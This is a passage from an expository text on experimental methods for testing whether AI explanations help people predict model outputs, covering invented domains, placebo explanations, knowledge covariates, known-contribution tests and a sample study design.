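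### Models that defy expectation

Instead of selecting items, researchers can use a model that rarely gives the answer people expect, as González and colleagues did for question answering. Subjects then can't predict the model's output well just by answering the questions correctly.

With only two labels, though, people might still do well by reversing their answers. If the model is right 10% of the time, an expert who is right 95% of the time will match it on only 14% of the items. If the expert notices that the model is usually wrong and always gives the opposite answer, they will match it on 86%, still relying on prior knowledge and not needing an explanation. People didn't manage this with the reversed alcohol app, where they scored 42%, but only a group without explanations can show whether they do it in a given study.

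An odd model may also be easier or harder to explain than an ordinary one. González and colleagues recommend including models of varying quality, which resembles deciding in practice which model is safe to deploy. They also suggest removing ambiguous questions, because people tend to interpret them in line with their beliefs, and paying crowdworkers for accuracy instead of speed. These steps may make people rely less on their beliefs, but they don't measure how much people still do.

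### Invented domains

González and colleagues also recommend fictitious domains, in which nobody knows the right answers. Lage and colleagues used aliens for this purpose, and Slack and colleagues used unnamed features. *Let's Go to the Alien Zoo* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022) turned the idea into a game that other researchers can adapt.

Players looked after a pack of aliens called shubs. At each feeding, they chose up to six leaves from each of five plants, and a decision tree predicted how much the pack would grow or shrink. Growth depended on the right combination of three plants in the harder version and on two plants in the easier one. After every second feeding, out of twelve, players saw a summary of their last two choices. Half of them also saw a counterfactual explanation, a different choice that would have had a better result.

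In the harder version, no participant without explanations had raised the pack above its minimum of two by the end. Participants with explanations improved steadily and were significantly ahead from the ninth feeding. In the easier version, those with explanations were ahead from the fifth feeding, and all of them knew that the most important plant mattered, compared with 57% of those without explanations. The final analysis included 39 people in the harder version and 43 in the easier one.

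An invented domain removes knowledge of the right answers, but people can still bring related beliefs to the study and form new ones during it. Kuhl and colleagues overstate their case when they argue that prior beliefs can't affect their results because everyone is a novice at feeding aliens. People have beliefs about food, such as that more of a healthy plant is better. The researchers seem to have anticipated this one, since they made the most important plant stop helping at six leaves so that players couldn't succeed just by choosing as much of it as possible. They also acknowledge that players may form a wrong theory early on and then look only for evidence that supports it.

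Players in the game also try to get a high output instead of predicting one, so it is not quite a replay test. They could do this by copying the meal in the explanation, without understanding why it was better. In the harder version, players with explanations were better at identifying which plants mattered, so they had learned more than which meal to copy. In the easier version, players with and without explanations were about equally good at this overall, although the packs of players with explanations grew much more. Copying could account for some of that difference, but Kuhl and colleagues think their measure of knowledge may have been too crude to detect what players had learned.

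Studies that remove domain knowledge can still disagree. Kuhl and colleagues contrast their results with a 2009 experiment by Lim, Dey and Avrahami, which used features called A, B and C and outputs called a and b. People who saw "what if" explanations in that experiment did no better than people who saw none. Neither study let people use knowledge of a real subject, so such knowledge can't explain the difference. Kuhl and colleagues suggest that their game was more engaging and let people act on each explanation, whereas Lim and colleagues' participants read one explanation after another before a separate test.

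Kuhl and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other tasks and people. *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (2022), a second study with the game, compared explanations that changed the player's choice as little as possible with explanations restricted to plausible choices. Players learned more from the smallest changes, but they had no way to tell whether a meal was plausible for an alien. Plausibility might matter more to someone applying for a loan, who would immediately see that advice to become ten years younger was useless.

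### Random and faulty explanations

An explanation can raise the score just by making people look at the input for longer. Random explanations help to rule this out, because they take up the same space on the screen but contain no information about the model. With three groups, researchers can divide the gain into two parts:

gain = (random − none) + (real − random).

An explanation can affect people's predictions both by giving them something extra to look at and through what it contains, so it matters to test for each effect. Nguyen's study included random highlights but no group without highlights, so the random ones may have distracted workers and made the real ones seem more helpful than they were.

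In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020), Chu, Roy and Andreas compared accurate, faulty and random saliency maps. Their 1,058 participants guessed people's ages from photographs, and most also saw a neural network's prediction, with or without a map. The predictions always came from the same network, so the researchers could vary the map's quality without changing the model's. The faulty maps came from a second network trained on photographs whose background brightness depended on the person's age. The random maps highlighted areas near the edge of the picture.

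| What participants saw | Average error in years |
|---|---|
| Photograph only | 10.0 |
| Prediction | 8.4 |
| Prediction and accurate map | 8.0 |
| Prediction and faulty map | 8.5 |
| Prediction and random map | 8.7 |

Seeing the prediction helped, but the type of map made no significant difference. Participants also rated the random maps as fairly easy to understand and reasonable (4.7 out of 7, compared with 5.4 for the accurate maps), which is more evidence that ratings are a poor guide to quality.

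The study could have missed a small effect of the maps. It had a 93% chance of detecting a difference of one year, but the results for the accurate and random maps differed by only 0.7 years. Participants also saw the model's prediction and estimated the person's true age, so this wasn't a replay test. A replay test would have to hide the prediction and ask participants to guess it. Random maps would be a better control in that test than the faulty ones, which often highlighted the face as well as the background and so might have been partly accurate for the first network too.

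*Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020) used random explanations as a placebo. In each of ten trials, 796 participants saw explanations from two models that predicted the prices of Airbnb listings, and chose the model they thought would be more accurate. The researchers had trained one model on listings from New York and the other on listings from Los Angeles, then tested both on New York.

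With random explanations, people should have been right half the time, but they were right 54.8% of the time. On the version of the data with more features, many of them empty, the figure was 60.2%. The researchers suspect that people chose the model with the lower error shown on the screen, against the instructions. This strategy would have been right in six out of ten trials with that version.

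With the same data, people who saw SHAP explanations chose correctly 69.5% of the time, which is 19.5 points better than guessing but only 9.3 points better than the placebo. People who saw the placebo therefore had a clue that didn't come from the explanations. A placebo can't show why a real explanation fails to beat it. The explanation may contain nothing useful, or people may not know how to read it.

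### Measuring what people know

Random assignment spreads prior knowledge evenly across large groups, but it doesn't show what that knowledge does. To find out, researchers can test people's knowledge before the study and include the result in their analysis as a covariate:

score = *β*₀ + *β*₁*E* + *β*₂*K* + *β*₃*EK*.

*E* is 1 for subjects who see explanations and 0 for the others, and *K* is the subject's score on the knowledge test. *β*₂ measures how much knowledge raises the baseline, and *β*₃ measures how the gain from explanations changes with knowledge.

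In the earlier example, with *K* = 1 for the expert and 0 for the novice, *β*₃ would be about −0.08 only because the expert's baseline is higher.

Using prior knowledge as a covariate also can't show that knowledge caused a difference. People who know more about medicine may be more patient or better at arithmetic, and either could help them use an explanation. The knowledge test has to measure the right kind of knowledge, too. A quiz about diagnoses, for example, wouldn't measure what people know about how models make mistakes.

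Dinu and colleagues used a weaker version of this control. After the task, they surveyed participants about their education and their knowledge and experience of computers and data. People can be bad at judging what they know, and the task itself may have affected their answers.

Dinu and colleagues combined these answers with a method from psychometrics, the study of how to measure mental abilities. Exam designers use it to separate how able each student is from how hard each question is. The probability that a person answers an item correctly is

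*P* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*α* + *β* + *Xθ*)),

where *α* is the person's ability, *β* is how easy the item is, and *Xθ* adds the effects of everything else, such as the kind of explanation and the survey answers. This makes it less likely that an explanation will look good only because its group had abler people or easier items.

In the Airbnb study, the variation between items was larger than the variation between people and larger than almost every other effect. A study with only a few items may therefore give quite different results depending on which items the researchers choose. This is a useful warning for replay studies, although the Airbnb task was to choose between models.

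The method can't separate prior knowledge from other abilities, because *α* combines everything that makes a person better at the task. Dinu and colleagues suggest that *α* reflects knowledge, experience and perhaps personality, but they can't tell how much each contributes.

The model also measures effects in log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of a right answer to the probability of a wrong one. In the worked example, the expert's log odds rise by 0.40 and the novice's by 0.55, although the normalised gain is the same for both. The normalised gain is the better measure in this example, because the explanation either settles the answer on a trial or has no effect. If explanations make people slightly more likely to be right on every trial, log odds may be a better measure.

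### Should subjects see the explanation during the test?

To prevent leakage, the forward test in *Evaluating Explainable AI* hid the explanations while subjects made their predictions. González and colleagues object that unless the task is very easy, subjects can't see enough examples to learn how the model behaves, so they rely on their prior beliefs instead. González and colleagues also object that the test differs systematically from the practice phase. In their own study, subjects could see the highlights throughout, which risked leakage even though the number of highlighted words was limited.

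Their complaint has some support. Subjects in *Evaluating Explainable AI* couldn't look back at the examples, and some said they had trouble remembering what they had learned. But Colin and colleagues also hid the explanations during the test, and their crowdworkers still learned that a classifier was using the background to tell huskies from wolves, so people can learn a model's behaviour this way if the pattern is simple enough.

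Part of the disagreement is about memory, which researchers could address separately by leaving the practice examples and their explanations on the screen while hiding explanations of the test items. In Poché and colleagues' tests of language models, the explained examples were already in the same prompt as the questions. Their gains were still small, so poor memory can't be the only reason that explanations fail to help, at least for language models.

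Hiding the explanation during the test is better for finding out whether explanations teach people how a model behaves, because leakage can't produce a good score. When the explanation is visible, people may do well without having learned anything about the model. However, people may do badly on the hidden test even if the explanation was accurate about its own review, because the weight of "hilarious" in that review may not apply to the next.

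Counterfactual simulation is a compromise, since subjects can see an explanation but it doesn't directly reveal the output they have to predict.

### Comparing explanations with known contributions

Akhavan Rahnama prefers a test without human subjects. In this test, researchers take a model simple enough that they can see exactly what each feature contributed, then check whether an explanation method finds the same contributions.

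A common choice is logistic regression, in which the weighted sum of the features is the log odds of an output. Suppose that the weights are 2 and −1, and that an input has the values 0.5 and 3. Leaving out any starting value, the contributions are

2 × 0.5 = 1 and −1 × 3 = −3.

In this example, the first feature contributes 1 to the log odds and the second contributes −3, so the log odds are −2, a probability of about 12%. A perfect explanation would list those two contributions. Some earlier tests compared explanations with the model's weights instead, but Akhavan Rahnama points out that the weights are the same for every input. Here the first feature has the larger weight, but the second contributed three times as much in magnitude.

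Akhavan Rahnama argues that only this kind of test avoids the blame problem, because the correct contributions come from the model, so if LIME reports something else, the error must be LIME's. This is mostly right, but two methods can disagree without either being wrong. For example, SHAP measures contributions relative to the average prediction. If the average input is (0.5, 1), the first feature has its average value, so SHAP gives it a contribution of 0 to the log odds. The second is 2 above average, so its contribution is −2. These differ from 1 and −3 because SHAP uses a different baseline.

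The result can also depend on how researchers measure similarity. Suppose the true contributions are (1, −3), and one explanation gives (2, −6) while another gives (0, −3). Cosine similarity compares only the proportions, so it gives the first explanation a perfect score. Euclidean distance also reflects the sizes, so it ranks the second explanation higher, at a distance of 1 from the true contributions compared with 3.2 for the first. Akhavan Rahnama makes the same point, although all three measures favour the same explanation in the supporting example.

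The bigger limitation is that the test measures accuracy, not comprehension. In the apartment experiments, the eight coefficients were exactly right, but showing them didn't help people predict the model's output. A subject who sees the contributions 1 and −3 also has to know to add them, and that a negative total makes the output unlikely.

Success on a simple model may not carry over to an opaque one, as Akhavan Rahnama acknowledges. LIME explains every model with a weighted sum, so it has an advantage when the model is a weighted sum too. A neural network can combine features in ways that don't obviously split into separate contributions. Suppose a model multiplies two features, with values 0.5 and 3, to get an output of 1.5. Setting either feature to zero removes the whole 1.5. We could credit each feature with half of the output or with all of it, and the model doesn't determine which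 is right.

### An example study

Researchers could combine known contributions with several of the controls above. Suppose they use the same logistic regression to predict from two readings, lum and drith, whether an imaginary crystal is stable. They randomly assign 400 people to four groups of 100. Two groups read a briefing that explains the readings and how to recognise a stable crystal, while the other two read an unrelated text of the same length. In each pair, one group then studies practice crystals with the model's outputs and the exact contributions, and the other studies the same crystals with only the outputs. Finally, everyone predicts the model's output for 20 new crystals, without explanations for them but with the practice material still on the screen.

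Because the researchers assign the briefing at random, they can estimate the causal effect of knowledge on participants' predictions, which they couldn't do by just measuring knowledge and including it as a covariate. A short quiz would check that participants had understood the briefing.

Suppose the model is right about 80% of the test crystals and people who read the briefing are right about 90%. If their mistakes are unrelated, people with only the briefing get a replay score of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%. For simplicity, suppose people with neither the briefing nor the explanation learn nothing from the practice outputs and score 50%. The items don't need to be balanced, because the briefing-only group shows how well people do from knowledge alone.

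| Neither | Briefing only | Explanation only | Both | What the pattern points to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 74% | 65% | 82% | The explanation: it helps people with or without the briefing |
| 50% | 74% | 50% | 74% | The reader: only knowledge raises the score |
| 50% | 74% | 50% | 82% | Both: people need the briefing to use the explanation |
| 50% | 74% | 65% | 74% | Both: the explanation helps only people without beliefs of their own |

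In the top row, the raw gain is 15 points without the briefing and 8 with it, but the normalised gain is 0.30 in both cases, so the briefing hasn't made the explanation less useful.

The contributions are exact, so if the explanation doesn't help anyone, inaccuracy can't be the reason. The display may be confusing, people may not have tried, or they may need more practice. The researchers could then change the display or the amount of practice and see whether scores improve. They could also replace the exact contributions with LIME's. If people do well with the exact contributions but not with LIME's, and LIME's are far from the true values, that inaccuracy is probably the reason. A group that sees random contributions would show whether people benefit just from having more to look at.

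Scoring people's predictions separately for the model's correct and incorrect outputs would also show whether the explanation overcomes their beliefs about the crystals. If it does, it should improve predictions most where the model is wrong.

The study would need to be fairly large. With about 100 people per group and a standard deviation of 15 percentage points in individual scores, each explanation gain would have a margin of error of about 4 points. The difference between the two gains would have a margin of about 6 points because it depends on all four groups. With ten people per group, these margins would be about 13 and 19 points, too wide to tell most of the patterns in the table apart.

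A short briefing is also a poor substitute for years of experience. People may give up a belief about imaginary crystals more easily than one about medicine or crime, so the study could underestimate how often real experts ignore an explanation. Testing doctors on a medical model would be more realistic, but researchers couldn't randomly assign medical expertise.
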